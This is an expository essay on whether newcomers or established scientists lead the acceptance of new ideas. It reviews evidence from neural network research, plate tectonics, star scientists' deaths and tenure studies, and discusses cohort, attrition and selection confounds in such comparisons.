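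Few people have worked on this question in this way. Diamond's 2008 survey lists five works on age and the acceptance of theories, four of which he wrote or co-wrote. The fifth is *Planck's Principle Revisited* (1995) by Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mark Walker. Levin and Stephan had already made the human capital argument. The list omits a study in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics before younger ones. Sobchuk and Beheim cite a review by Jones and colleagues that covered a wider range of quantitative work and judged the evidence for Planck's principle "more generally mixed".

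### Who entered neural network research

Age can't explain who took which side in an early machine learning dispute over neural networks. A neural network is a program, loosely modelled on the brain, that learns from data instead of following a programmer's rules. Neural networks underlie today's AI systems, but for years most computer scientists thought they were a dead end. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early one, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading figures in the rival approach of programming computers with symbols and rules, published an analysis of its limits. All three were born within a year of each other.

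In *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, the management researchers Rappa and Debackere (1991) estimate that no more than a few hundred people worldwide worked on neural networks in the early 1970s. By the end of the 1980s there were several thousand. Rappa and Debackere wanted to know whether those who joined before the field was respectable differed from those who came later, and whether students led the way.

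They found more than 3,000 neural network researchers in the publications of 1988 and 1989. In February 1990 they posted a twelve-page questionnaire to the 2,037 researchers, in 35 countries, whose addresses they could find. They received 720 replies, a response rate of 38%. They chose a cut-off date from the history of the field, and called the earliest quarter of entrants pioneers.

Nearly 70% of the pioneers had been students when they began, compared with about 40% of the later entrants. This seems to support the view that newcomers lead. But the later entrants included many people in companies and government laboratories, who tend to take up a subject after their studies. When Rappa and Debackere looked only at the 377 respondents in universities, the figure for later entrants rose to 54%. Their percentages imply roughly these numbers:

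| | Pioneers | Later entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Began as students | 66 | 152 |
| Began after graduating | 29 | 130 |

Of the academics who began as students, 30% were pioneers, compared with 18% of those who began after graduating. But whether someone began as a student explains only about 2% of the variation in who was a pioneer.

Rappa and Debackere were more interested in what the pioneers had in common. They asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 7, how much various considerations influenced their decision to work on neural networks. Pioneers put more weight than later entrants on the intellectual appeal of the subject, and less on funding, the successes of others and the opinions of leading researchers. Students and graduates gave similar answers, except that money mattered less to students. Among the pioneers, graduates cared more than students about the intellectual appeal and less about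 the chance to build a company.

The same pattern appeared when Rappa and Debackere asked how long people would stay if progress continued at its current rate. Pioneers planned to continue for more than ten years, while later entrants planned on two to five, whether they were students or had finished their studies. Rappa and Debackere concluded that a "pioneering spirit" is present from the start of a career and does not depend on rank. If so, someone looking for early adopters would do better to ask people what attracts them to a problem than when they received their doctorates.

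This conclusion is vulnerable because the survey covered only people who had stayed in the field. Pioneers who gave up while neural networks were out of favour were not included, so it isn't surprising that those who remained were determined. The respondents were also recalling decisions they had made years before, and someone who joined an unpopular field that later succeeded may like to remember having been indifferent to other people's opinions.

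Rappa and Debackere raise another difficulty with the count of students. Pioneers who started after graduating were about ten years older than the student pioneers, so more of them may have retired by 1990. For retirement or departure to explain the whole difference between students and graduates, about 27 graduate pioneers would have to be missing in addition to the 29 who replied, or nearly half of all graduate pioneers. The graduates started at thirty-four on average, so one who began in the early 1970s would have been in his early fifties in 1990. Retirement alone probably did not remove that many, though some may have moved to other subjects.

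Even if students did lead the move into neural networks, that would not necessarily mean they were more open to new ideas. Most people enter any field as students, and estimating how open students are would require knowing how many could have chosen neural networks and didn't. Rappa and Debackere also note that doctoral students usually let their supervisors largely choose their topics. Student pioneers were more likely than later student entrants to be at top-ranked universities, which may mean that those universities were able to let students take a chance, or that they had professors who already worked on neural networks.

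### Early adopters outside science

The largest count of studies on age and new ideas comes from research on how innovations spread. Many of the early studies in this field were about farmers deciding whether to plant a new kind of seed. In the third edition of *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), the American sociologist Everett Rogers counted 228 studies that had compared the ages of earlier and later adopters. About half found no relationship, 33% found that earlier adopters were older, and 19% found that they were younger.

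Rogers concluded that earlier adopters do not differ in age from later ones. In the same body of research, he found that early adoption was more consistently linked to education, social status and contact with people outside one's own community. This fits the view that training and contacts matter more than age.

A count of this kind gives a survey of fifty farmers the same weight as a survey of five thousand, and it records any result that is not statistically significant as no relationship. Small studies could therefore hide a modest advantage for the young, but they could not easily make the significant results favour the old by almost two to one, as Rogers found. If the young were generally quicker to adopt and the studies were merely too small to detect it, most of the significant results should still have favoured the young.

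A farmer needs land and money to adopt a tractor, and people accumulate both with age. The nearest equivalents in science are a laboratory and a permanent post, which only some innovations require. A doctoral student can take up a new theory without any equipment, but cannot buy a new kind of microscope.

### Whether small samples missed a real effect

Those who think newcomers adopt new ideas first can reply that historians studied too few people. Packalen and Bhattacharya found a gap of only seven percentage points between beginners' and veterans' papers. A historian who studied 117 scientists, half beginners and half veterans, would find a difference of that size statistically significant only about one time in six. Getting a significant result four times out of five would require nearly a thousand scientists.

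Some of these results rest on samples too small to detect modest differences reliably. The finding that age made no difference to how quickly British scientists converted is based on about fifty people. If the true correlation between age and speed had been 0.2, which is modest but worth knowing about, a study of that size would have failed to detect it about seven times in ten. Rappa and Debackere compared the motives of about 66 student pioneers with those of 29 graduate ones, enough to reliably detect only a substantial difference.

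But the reply does not apply to the results most often cited against Planck. Age affected who accepted evolution by 1869, and year of birth affected who became a cliometrician. The samples were large enough to show these effects, which the authors called small because they explained less than 10% of the variation. That is still several times the share that career age explains in the biomedical papers, which is under 1%.

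The ratios are much closer together. By the rough estimate above, thirty-year-olds were about 1.6 times as likely as sixty-year-olds to accept evolution. Students were 1.7 times as likely as graduates to take up neural networks early, and beginners' papers were 1.5 times as likely as veterans' to use new ideas. The agreement is partly luck, because the comparisons involve different ages and kinds of adoption, and the evolution figure has a wide margin of error. Still, the two camps seem to be looking at differences of similar size.

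The low share of variation also doesn't establish that specialty, training and contacts matter more. When the outcome is yes or no, even a strong influence can leave most of the variation unexplained, as the figures for 1869 show. The unexplained part includes chance, mistakes in classifying people and whatever else affected whether a naturalist read the *Origin* sympathetically. To show that specialty outweighs age, a study would have to measure both for the same scientists and compare their effects.

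## The view that established scientists lead or block change

In a 1988 paper, the sociologist Peter Messeri studied how North American earth scientists decided whether continents move. He recorded their career ages, and also their research interests and professional eminence in case those explained any apparent effect of age. Older scientists accepted the idea sooner, but only while most of their colleagues still rejected it.

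This is the best evidence for the view that a scientist's standing matters more than career age. Standing means job security, reputation and influence over who gets posts and money. It usually grows with career age, so people can mistake its effects for those of age. A professor with a permanent post can defend an idea that would keep a postdoc from getting another job, but the professor's presence can also keep other people's ideas out of a field.

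### Geologists and moving continents

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, argued in the 1910s that the continents had drifted apart. He was right that they fit together but could not convincingly explain what moved them, and during the 1920s opponents attacked the theory so harshly that few geologists would defend it. British geophysicists revived the idea in the mid-1950s while reconstructing the Earth's ancient magnetic field. Around 1960 Harry Hess of Princeton, then in his mid-fifties, proposed that the sea floor spreads outwards from ridges in the oceans. Most earth scientists still rejected any large sideways movement of the crust. In 1966 and 1967, findings from marine geology, magnetism and the study of earthquakes convinced many of them. By the early 1970s the great majority accepted plate tectonics, the theory that the crust consists of large plates that move slowly over the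 layer beneath.

Messeri read the publications of 96 earth scientists who were doing relevant research in those years and identified the year each began research that assumed a moving crust instead of a fixed one. He therefore dated changes in their research, not in their private opinions.

Up to 1963, scientists who had adopted the new view had been in science an average of 19 years longer than those who had not. For those who adopted it in 1964, the gap was 23 years, so they must have averaged at least 23 years in science, which would make them about fifty or older. From 1966 the gap narrowed and then reversed. Hektoen International reports only that older geologists accepted the theory earlier than younger ones, leaving out the later reversal.

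Only a small number of scientists adopted the idea before 1966, but the gap in career age is too large to be explained by chance. If just five of the 96 had adopted early, and career ages had a standard deviation of ten years, chance would typically produce a gap of four or five years, about a quarter of the one Messeri found. A bigger weakness in the evidence is that early adopters often know each other. If several of them had worked with Hess, his influence might explain their choice better than their seniority does.

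Messeri's sample also leaves out Britain, where interest in drift had revived first. Fred Vine was still a doctoral student at Cambridge in 1963, when he and his supervisor, Drummond Matthews, published the explanation of magnetic stripes on the sea floor that became one of the main arguments for spreading. A student could perhaps take this risk more easily at Cambridge than in the United States. But young scientists may also have been as ready as older ones to take up the idea and needed only an interested supervisor.

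Messeri found the same sequence in H. Gilman McCann's study of the chemical revolution, which examined scientific papers from 1760 to 1795. Over the whole period, younger authors used Lavoisier's oxygen theory more than older ones. But the first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier, although he had put his hopes in the young. Younger authors pulled ahead only after 1785, when the field as a whole was adopting the theory. The early converts' friendship with Lavoisier may have mattered more than their secure positions.

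### Why the age gap should reverse

Messeri's explanation depends on how risky an idea is to hold. While most of a field considers a theory heretical, adopting it can damage a career, so early adoption depends on who can withstand that damage. Once the theory has a sizeable following, the risk is small, and factors that favour the young, such as having fewer old commitments, determine who adopts it sooner.

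A small model shows when the reversal should come. Let A be the share of the field that already accepts the idea. The penalty for backing it openly shrinks as A grows, because fewer colleagues are left to disapprove. Say that the penalty is P × (1 − A) for a scientist without a secure job and Q × (1 − A) for a senior one, where Q is smaller than P. The senior scientist also pays a fixed cost K for giving up established methods. The young scientist then has more to lose than the senior one as long as

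P × (1 − A) > Q × (1 − A) + K

which is the same as

A < 1 − K / (P − Q)

With P = 10, Q = 2 and K = 4, the turning point comes when half the field has accepted the idea. When a tenth of the field has accepted it, the young scientist loses 9 by adopting it and the senior one loses 5.8. When nine tenths have accepted it, the young scientist loses 1 and the senior one loses 4.2.

If K is as large as the difference between P and Q, young scientists lead from the start. We would expect this for a laboratory technique such as the polymerase chain reaction. Nobody endangered a career by using it, so P and Q were close to zero and only the effort of learning it mattered. Messeri's theory is therefore compatible with Packalen and Bhattacharya's finding that scientists near the beginning of their careers try new ideas most often. The two views differ on ideas that scientists are punished for adopting.

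The reversal would also change what a small age effect means. If older scientists lead early in an episode and younger ones lead later, the two gaps will partly cancel when a historian pools the whole episode. People who think age explains little might therefore be averaging two strong, opposite effects. But Hull and his colleagues found that age made no difference to how quickly British scientists accepted evolution. This is a problem for Messeri's account, because evolution was controversial in the early 1860s and the first converts should have been older. One possible answer is that some naturalists, like Darwin, lived on private incomes and had no post to lose.

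### Does security make scientists bolder?

The theory assumes that people with secure posts use their freedom. This can be checked at American universities, where most professors work for several years on probation and then either receive tenure, a job for life, or have to leave. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 academics in 15 disciplines from five years before they received tenure to five years after. About two thirds took up at least one new topic after tenure, and about a third dropped an old one, though almost everyone continued at least one earlier line of work.

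After the researchers got tenure, more of their papers combined earlier work in unusual ways, and fewer were among the 5% most cited in their subfield and year. Greater risk-taking should produce this pattern, which is also some evidence against Packalen and Bhattacharya's doubts about tenure.

But novelty rose gradually, with no obvious break in the year of tenure, whereas the trend in the number of papers changed abruptly that year. Tripodi and colleagues call the link between tenure and novelty a correlation. Cui and colleagues found that papers grow more novel throughout a career, so experience could account for much of the increase. Unusual references are also a mild form of risk-taking, since a chemist who draws on ecology risks less than an American geologist did in 1962 by arguing that Africa had moved.

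### The conformist middle

Sociologists have long suspected that people of middling status conform most, while those at the top and bottom are freer to deviate. Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman restated this idea in 2001 and tested it on Silicon Valley legal services and on investment advice. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2001) used their work to help explain why Wall Street analysts were so reluctant to report bad news about companies. Profit was surely one reason, and concern for status was another.

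On this view, someone at the top can break a convention without anyone doubting that they belong, and someone at the bottom has no acceptance to lose. People in the middle might rise or fall, and they depend on others' approval, so they have the strongest reason to behave as others expect. Phillips and Zuckerman expected this only under certain conditions, which concern what people want, how the status order works and what kind of act counts as deviant.

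Psychologists have since found in experiments that the prospect of losing status makes people of middle status think more narrowly. By contrast, creativity rose steadily with power. Power and status do not always go together in a university. The head of a large laboratory in an unfashionable field controls money and posts, while a celebrated retired professor may have only the respect of colleagues.

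Messeri and the status theorists agree about high-status scientists but not about young ones. Messeri expected few young scientists among the first adopters of a controversial theory. The status theory allows for rebels both among secure scientists and among those with little to lose, so its prediction for a young scientist depends on that scientist's status. An assistant professor who will face a tenure decision in two years has middle status. A student who has not yet invested much in a field may be closer to the bottom, as may a scientist at an obscure college whom the leading departments would never hire. The physicist Sylvester James Gates took risks as a student and again late in a secure career, and both fit the status theory.

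Messeri's account is harder to apply to neural networks, because most of the pioneers Rappa and Debackere studied entered the field as students while it was out of favour. The status theory would predict this if students have little to lose and these students chose the subject themselves.

Tripodi and colleagues' data contain a hint that people in the middle do conform. Differences in publication rates among academics shrank until the year before tenure and widened after it. People about to face the same judgement seem to behave more alike, at least in how much they publish.

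If people in mid-career conform more than those at either end, career age can strongly affect acceptance of a new theory, but a test of whether acceptance rises or falls with age can miss the effect. Suppose 30% of students, 10% of untenured staff and 30% of senior professors accept a theory, and the groups are equal in size and evenly spaced in age. A straight line fitted to those figures is flat, even though untenured staff are a third as likely as the others to accept the theory.

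### When success slows people down

Security may free some scientists, but success can keep others doing what made them successful. The rise of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, is an example. In 2012 a network called AlexNet beat earlier programs by so much on a standard image recognition test that the field turned towards its methods. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) identified 5,359 researchers who had published at one of the two leading machine learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet, and tracked their papers at those conferences until 2022. They measured how similar in meaning each researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

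Previously successful researchers and those in established teams changed direction more slowly. Researchers who stuck to old subjects tended to publish more papers but, after 2012, to receive fewer citations. Researchers whose new work was ten points closer to their old work had papers that ranked nearly two percentiles lower in citations among papers from the same conference and year. The difference is modest, but Bao and colleagues argue that it let less established researchers gain ground while the leaders were still in the field, because the change made the expertise behind the leaders' advantage less valuable.

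This can be reconciled with Messeri's finding about geologists, because Bao and colleagues studied the years in which deep learning was becoming respectable, when Messeri would also expect less established researchers to move faster. Before 2012 most machine learning researchers thought deep networks impractical and theoretically inelegant. The main champions of deep networks were Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and in 2013 LeCun and Bengio had enough standing to help found a conference on the subject. Hinton and Bengio later became concerned about advanced AI, when they were already senior. The similarity score changes with any change of subject, however, including moves unrelated to deep learning, so it is a rough guide to who adopted the new approach.

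### When eminent scientists die

Blocking is harder to observe than leading, because the papers it prevents are never written. The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for it in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by comparing fields before and after the deaths of their leading figures. They began with 12,935 elite American life scientists, about 5% of the profession, whom they selected mainly by funding, citations, patents, prizes and membership of the national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

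A subfield can grow or decline for many reasons, so the economists compared subfields that had lost a star with similar ones. One of the 452 stars was Ira Herskowitz, a biologist in San Francisco who died of cancer in 2003. In 1998 he had published a paper in *Science* on how yeast forms spores. The economists used a program from the US National Library of Medicine to find articles on closely related subjects, and treated this set as one subfield. They then looked for papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, by eminent scientists of similar age who were still alive. One match was a paper on the hepatitis C virus by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. Doing this for every star gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading figure and 31,142 that had not.

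For each subfield they counted the papers published every year, leaving out the star's own, and estimated how the count changed after the death relative to the matched subfields. Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Since collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, the two changes combine to

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ 5.4%

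which is close to the 5.2% that the economists estimated for all authors together. That overall rise was too small for them to distinguish from no change, but the shift from insiders to outsiders was clear and kept growing for years. Before the deaths there was no sign of it.

The newcomers to these subfields were mostly established scientists from elsewhere who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive. Only about 1% of the papers in these subfields came from people publishing for the first time. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions, using recent ideas from outside it and seldom citing the star. Their work was unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. By the disruption index, however, these papers did not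 overturn earlier work, so the changes were not revolutions of the kind Planck had in mind, even on a small scale.

The stars' reputations seem to have kept rivals out more than any control over grants and journals did. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that judge applications to the National Institutes of Health, and another three had edited journals. Where the star had more citations than the typical member of the group, papers by outsiders rose by about 13% after the star's death, compared with 4% for the less cited stars. Outsiders apparently did not want to challenge someone so much more prominent than they were.

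Surviving colleagues mattered too. After the death of one of the more eminent stars, outsiders published about 14% more papers if few or none of the star's collaborators had sat on funding panels, but there was no detectable rise if more of them had. Outsiders also entered a subfield less often when its members mostly worked with one another. Azoulay and colleagues treat these contrasts as suggestive, because they are correlations and some of the differences cannot be distinguished from chance.

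The results also do not establish that science as a whole gained. The outsiders did not publish more in total, so their work in the dead star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues concluded in the working paper's abstract that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published version they added that a gatekeeper can help a young field agree on its methods, and they declined to draw policy conclusions.

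Azoulay and colleagues studied who controls a field. They did not measure anyone's beliefs, so their study provides no evidence about the age at which people change their minds. The outsiders may have held the same opinions for years and seen no point in acting on them. Most of the effect also came from stars who died relatively young, while the deaths of older stars made little difference. If scientists' growing rigidity with age had been holding these subfields back, the deaths of the oldest stars should have had the largest effect.

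### What would tell the views apart

A researcher could test the three views against each other by following a controversial idea from its first appearance and recording each scientist's career age, job security and reputation.

| What to observe | If newcomers adopt first | If age explains little | If standing matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age gap while the idea is disreputable | The young are ahead | Small | Secure scientists are ahead, perhaps with some who have little to lose |
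| Age gap once the idea is respectable | The young are ahead | Small | The young are ahead |
| Scientists of equal career age, with and without secure posts | Little difference | Little difference | The secure adopt a disreputable idea sooner |
| Departure of an older scientist | Helps a little, whoever leaves | Changes little | Helps mainly when the person was eminent |

The results in the second row fit both the first view and the third, and many studies of age and new ideas have looked at ideas that were already respectable. Most of the popular biomedical terms that Packalen and Bhattacharya studied were of this kind. Messeri's study of geologists is still the clearest case of dating a change in a field's opinion and then comparing ages before and after it.

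Another test would be to compare scientists' private and public opinions. If young scientists keep quiet because a scandal would do too much harm to their careers, more of them should accept a disreputable idea in an anonymous questionnaire than in print, and the difference should be smaller for professors with permanent posts. If young scientists haven't been persuaded, the share who accept the idea should be similar in both.

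The sample would have to include ideas that failed. The early senior supporters of plate tectonics look farsighted because they turned out to be right. But the security of a senior position also protected Samuel Warren Carey, a geology professor in Tasmania, who argued for decades that the continents had moved apart because the Earth was growing.

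## What confounds comparisons of young and old scientists

Most tests of Planck's principle compare younger scientists with older ones, but the two groups differ in more than career length. They entered science in different decades, and the older group no longer includes people who quit. The younger group may also work on different subjects, in different countries and with different kinds of colleagues. Any of these differences can create or hide a gap in adoption.

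### Aging, generations and events

Suppose a survey finds that 55% of students in a field hold a certain view, compared with 40% of faculty. The gap could be an age effect, in which people tend to give up the view as they become more senior. In that case, support among today's students will fall to 40% by the time they are faculty, new students will start at 55%, and overall opinion in the field will not change.

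The cause could also be a cohort effect, a lasting difference between people who entered the field at different times. In that case, 55% of today's students will still hold the view when they are professors. If a thirtieth of the faculty retires each year and former students take their places, the share of faculty who hold the view will rise by half a percentage point a year and reach 55% after thirty years. The survey results are equally consistent with this gradual change and with no change in the field.

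A single survey can't separate the effects of career age from those of entry year, however many people it includes, because career age equals the survey year minus the year of entry. In a 2026 survey, for example, everyone with a career age of ten entered in 2016. Such a survey also can't detect a period effect, a change that reaches everyone at about the same time, because all the respondents answer in the same year.

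Data from several years are better, but they do not remove the problem. Suppose that acceptance of an idea rises or falls steadily with all three:

acceptance = a × career age + p × year + c × entry year + a constant

Because entry year is the year minus career age, adding any number to both a and c and subtracting it from p leaves every prediction the same. Here is an invented field, surveyed twice, ten years apart, in which everyone moves up one stage between the surveys:

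| | First survey | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 55% | 65% |
| Junior faculty | 45% | 55% |
| Senior faculty | 35% | 45% |

Two explanations would produce exactly these figures. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, and each generation entered the field ten points more favourable than the one before. Or perhaps everyone became ten points less favourable on moving up a stage, while some event made the whole field ten points more favourable. If new students stay at 65% and no further event occurs, junior faculty will rise to 65% and senior faculty to 55% under the first explanation, but neither group's figure will change under the second.

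Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data to understand individual belief*, write that no methodological trick solves this problem. A researcher has to add an assumption from outside the data, for example that a particular event could not have affected people who had already retired.

Psychologists studying how intelligence changes with age have had to separate the effects of age from those of birth year. According to Nintil, a seventy-year-old today does better on tests of mental ability than a seventy-year-old did fifty years ago. Comparing people of different ages on the same day therefore makes mental decline seem to start earlier than it does. Testing the same people repeatedly makes it seem to start later, because they get better at the tests with practice. After allowing for both errors, Nintil still favors the view that fluid intelligence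 declines early.

### When scientists leave

Selective attrition occurs when people with certain traits leave a field more often than others. Suppose 1,000 people enter a field and 300 of them work on a new idea. Jobs are scarce for those who pursue it, so 60% of them leave, compared with 40% of the other 700. That leaves 120 people who work on the idea and 420 who don't, so the share working on it falls from 30% to 22%. Veterans would look less interested in the idea than newcomers, even though nobody changed topic.

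If the new idea helped people's careers and the two rates of leaving were swapped, 39% of those who stayed would be working on it. Veterans would then look more open to it than newcomers, again without anyone changing topic.

Early setbacks push some scientists out. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly failed to win a National Institutes of Health grant with others who narrowly succeeded. A near miss led on average to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the agency's system over the next ten years. If reviewers dislike unorthodox proposals, some scientists who adopt new ideas will leave for that reason.

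But a single grant decision could not explain the hypothetical case. Even if reviewers' dislike lowered adopters' success rate by 20 percentage points, it would raise their rate of leaving by only about 2.5 points, not the 20 assumed above. A 20-point increase would require repeated rejections or added pressure from hiring committees. Some of those who disappeared from the agency's system may also have continued their research elsewhere.

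In biomedicine, attrition works in the opposite direction from the invented case. Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023), in *Publish or Perish*, studied 5.6 million biomedical articles published between 1980 and 2009. They counted each article's citations and the number of new important concepts in its title or abstract. A concept was important if it ranked in the top 0.1% by use among concepts that first appeared in the same year, and new if it was less than five years old.

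They estimated the effect of career age by comparing articles by different people at different career ages and, separately, articles by the same person at different times. If the people who leave resemble those who stay, the two methods should agree. The table shows how far the youngest authors lead those with more than thirty years of experience, separately for first authors and last authors, who are usually the supervisors.

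| Lead of the youngest authors, per article | Comparing different people | Comparing the same people over time |
|---|---|---|
| New concepts, first authors | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| New concepts, last authors | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Citations, first authors | 0.1 | 19.1 |
| Citations, last authors | 1.5 | 14.1 |

The average article used 0.33 new concepts and received 29.5 citations, so the declines within one person's career are large. Comparing different people shows only about two fifths of the decline in new concepts and very little of the decline in citations. Attrition therefore hides most of the career trend in biomedicine rather than explaining it, because scientists whose work attracts few citations tend to stop publishing early, which raises the average among those who remain. When Yu and colleagues looked only at articles whose last authors had careers of twenty years or more, citations fell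 with experience even in a comparison of different people.

Packalen and Bhattacharya compared different people at different career stages, so the gap they found between beginners and veterans probably understates how much individual scientists' use of new ideas declines. Attrition may also explain the dip they found among the very newest scientists. Yu and colleagues found the same dip when they compared different people, but when they followed the same people over time, those scientists used the most new concepts in their first papers. People who publish once and leave seem to lower the beginners' average.

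Comparing scientists with their own other work excludes people who published only once in a role, which leaves about a quarter fewer articles. Yu and colleagues removed the average for each year and subfield to separate aging from changes over time, but they acknowledge that this could attribute some of the effect of aging to those changes. Denser abstracts are unlikely to be the main reason younger first authors used more new important concepts. They also used more old ones, but their lead over the oldest authors was about 13% of the average for old concepts and 55% for new ones.

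### Young fields have many young adopters

Suppose a field has 700 students, of whom 10% adopt a new idea, and 300 senior scientists, of whom 15% do. The adopters are then 70 students and 45 senior scientists, so students make up 61% of adopters even though a student is less likely to adopt the idea than a senior scientist. Someone at a workshop on the idea would see mostly young people and might well conclude that the young were more open to it.

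In a fast-growing field, it is easiest to mistake a high share of newcomers among an idea's supporters for greater openness among newcomers. If a field grows by 20% a year and nobody leaves, 60% of its members arrived in the past five years. At 3% a year, the figure is 14%. Neural network research grew fast in the 1970s and 1980s, so many of its enthusiasts would have been recent arrivals even if newcomers were no more open to new ideas than anyone else.

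Counting adopters without accounting for the size of each age group can also make older scientists look more open to new ideas. Yu and colleagues report that the National Institutes of Health funds nearly twice as many researchers aged 56 or over as aged 40 or under. If 15% of the younger group and 10% of the older group adopted an idea, the older group would still make up about 57% of adopters.

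The age mix of scientists also changes for reasons unrelated to science. Nintil cites an analysis that attributes much of the recent rise in the average age of American scientists to the aging of the baby boom generation. An idea's supporters can therefore grow older on average even if scientists of each age adopt it as readily as before.

### Other differences between junior and senior scientists

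Young and old scientists write papers with different kinds of partners. Yu and colleagues describe this with a model in which only able scientists survive to run laboratories. An able student therefore works with an able professor, but once she is a professor herself, her students are a mixture. If an able junior partner contributes 10 units to a paper, a less able one contributes 4, and half of all students are able, the average quality of her papers falls by

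(10 − 4) × (1 − 0.5) = 3

even if she is as good as ever. Yu and colleagues allowed for this by taking account of who the first author was, and last authors' papers still declined.

Young and old scientists can differ in how often they accept a theory simply because they work in different specialties. Suppose a new subfield has 80 students and 20 senior scientists, and half of each group accept a theory. An older subfield has 40 students and 60 senior scientists, and a tenth of each group accept it. Overall, 37% of students and 20% of senior scientists accept the theory, although career stage makes no difference within either subfield. Differences in specialty probably do not explain the decline in citations. Yu and colleagues repeated their analysis in 289 large subfields, and in 275 of them, first authors received the most citations for work at the very start of their careers when the analysis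 compared papers by the same person.

Country can also confound the comparison. If many of the students in a survey come from one country and many of the professors from another, a difference between the countries would look like a difference between career stages.

Gender can also confound the comparison if women make up more of the junior ranks and hold different views on the question. Suppose that 60% of women and 45% of men are worried about some hazard, and that women are 40% of students and 20% of faculty. Then 51% of students and 48% of faculty are worried. The gap in this hypothetical example is only three points despite large differences in both opinion and numbers, so gender alone is unlikely to explain a fifteen-point gap.

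Differences in exposure can confound these comparisons, because scientists can't accept an idea they have never encountered. If 80% of students and 50% of faculty have encountered a theory, and half of those who have encountered it accept it, a survey will find 40% acceptance among students and 25% among faculty, even though the two groups are equally open to it. Researchers can detect this by asking respondents whether they have heard of the theory, but not by counting words in papers.

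Survey comparisons can also mislead when students and faculty differ in who replies. Suppose that 40% of both groups hold a view, but that students who hold it reply twice as often as students who don't, perhaps because the subject excites them. Then 57% of the students who reply will hold the view. If faculty reply at the same rate whatever they think, the survey will show a 17-point gap that doesn't exist. A high response rate reduces this risk, but in many surveys of scientists, well under half of the people contacted reply.

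The gap also depends on which sense of adoption a researcher measures. In a hypothetical sample of 100 postdocs and 100 professors, 60 postdocs and 50 professors might believe a theory, 40 postdocs and 25 professors might use it in papers, and 5 postdocs and 15 professors might defend it publicly. The postdocs would then lead on belief and use but not on public defence. Hull and his colleagues, Messeri, and Packalen and Bhattacharya each measured a different sense of adoption, which may account for some of the disagreement between their results.

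### Do adults change their minds?

Whether aging or generational differences explain the hypothetical gap between students and faculty depends partly on how often adults permanently change their views. Sociologists study this with panel surveys, which ask the same people the same questions several times. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined 183 measures of opinions and behaviour, from gender roles to churchgoing, in the General Social Survey. The survey interviewed groups of American adults three times, about two years apart.

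They wanted to separate lasting changes from passing ones, including careless answers. If people update their views, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If people have a settled view and merely waver around it, the first and second answers should be equally good predictors. They therefore estimated

third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

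Here β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The weight φ is 0.5 if views are settled and approaches 1 if changes persist.

One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had been wavering, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey took the extra 18 people, under 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. The true number may be nearer 37, because the estimate of 129 counts people who really changed as waverers, but that is still less than 2%.

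About 40% of the measures showed no sign of lasting change. Most of the others showed lasting change in less than 1% of people, and none showed it in more than 5%.

Young adults were somewhat more changeable, but only 22 of the 108 measures with some lasting change differed consistently by age, and on eight of those older people changed more. On a few questions, such as whether one can trust other people, the evidence of lasting change disappeared after the age of thirty. A cohort effect requires this pattern, in which people form a view when young and then keep it.

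All six questions about gay rights, then a prominent public issue, were exceptions and showed lasting change. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government also showed lasting change, especially among people whose interviews spanned the change of president in 2009. Changes in public behaviour, such as switching political parties or starting to attend church, lasted more often than changes in private opinion. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that friends and institutions sustain these changes in behaviour. Likewise, a scientist who moves to a new topic may be less likely to revert than one who has only changed an opinion, because the move brings new colleagues and equipment.

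Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same measures with a method that makes fuller use of all three answers. They treated each measure in each group of respondents as a separate case, for a total of 536. Settled views fitted best in 71% of cases, lasting updating fitted best in 16%, and the rest were unclear. They warned that settled views can still change, mainly in response to major public events.

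Four years may be too short to see slow change. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) analyzed 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries and found lasting change on 297 of them as people moved through life. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that this result is close to Kiley and Vaisey's, despite the apparent contradiction, because the average change was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. They also analyzed 609 items from seven surveys and found that change was common but generally small. It was smaller still among American college graduates, the group in these surveys most like scientists.

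These figures allow a rough test of the hypothetical survey. If opinions follow a bell curve and people above a certain point on it say yes, the difference between 55% and 40% is about 0.38 standard deviations. At 0.07 standard deviations per decade, aging would take more than fifty years to produce that difference, even if everyone moved in the same direction. A generational difference would be the better guess, if this view behaved like an ordinary social attitude.

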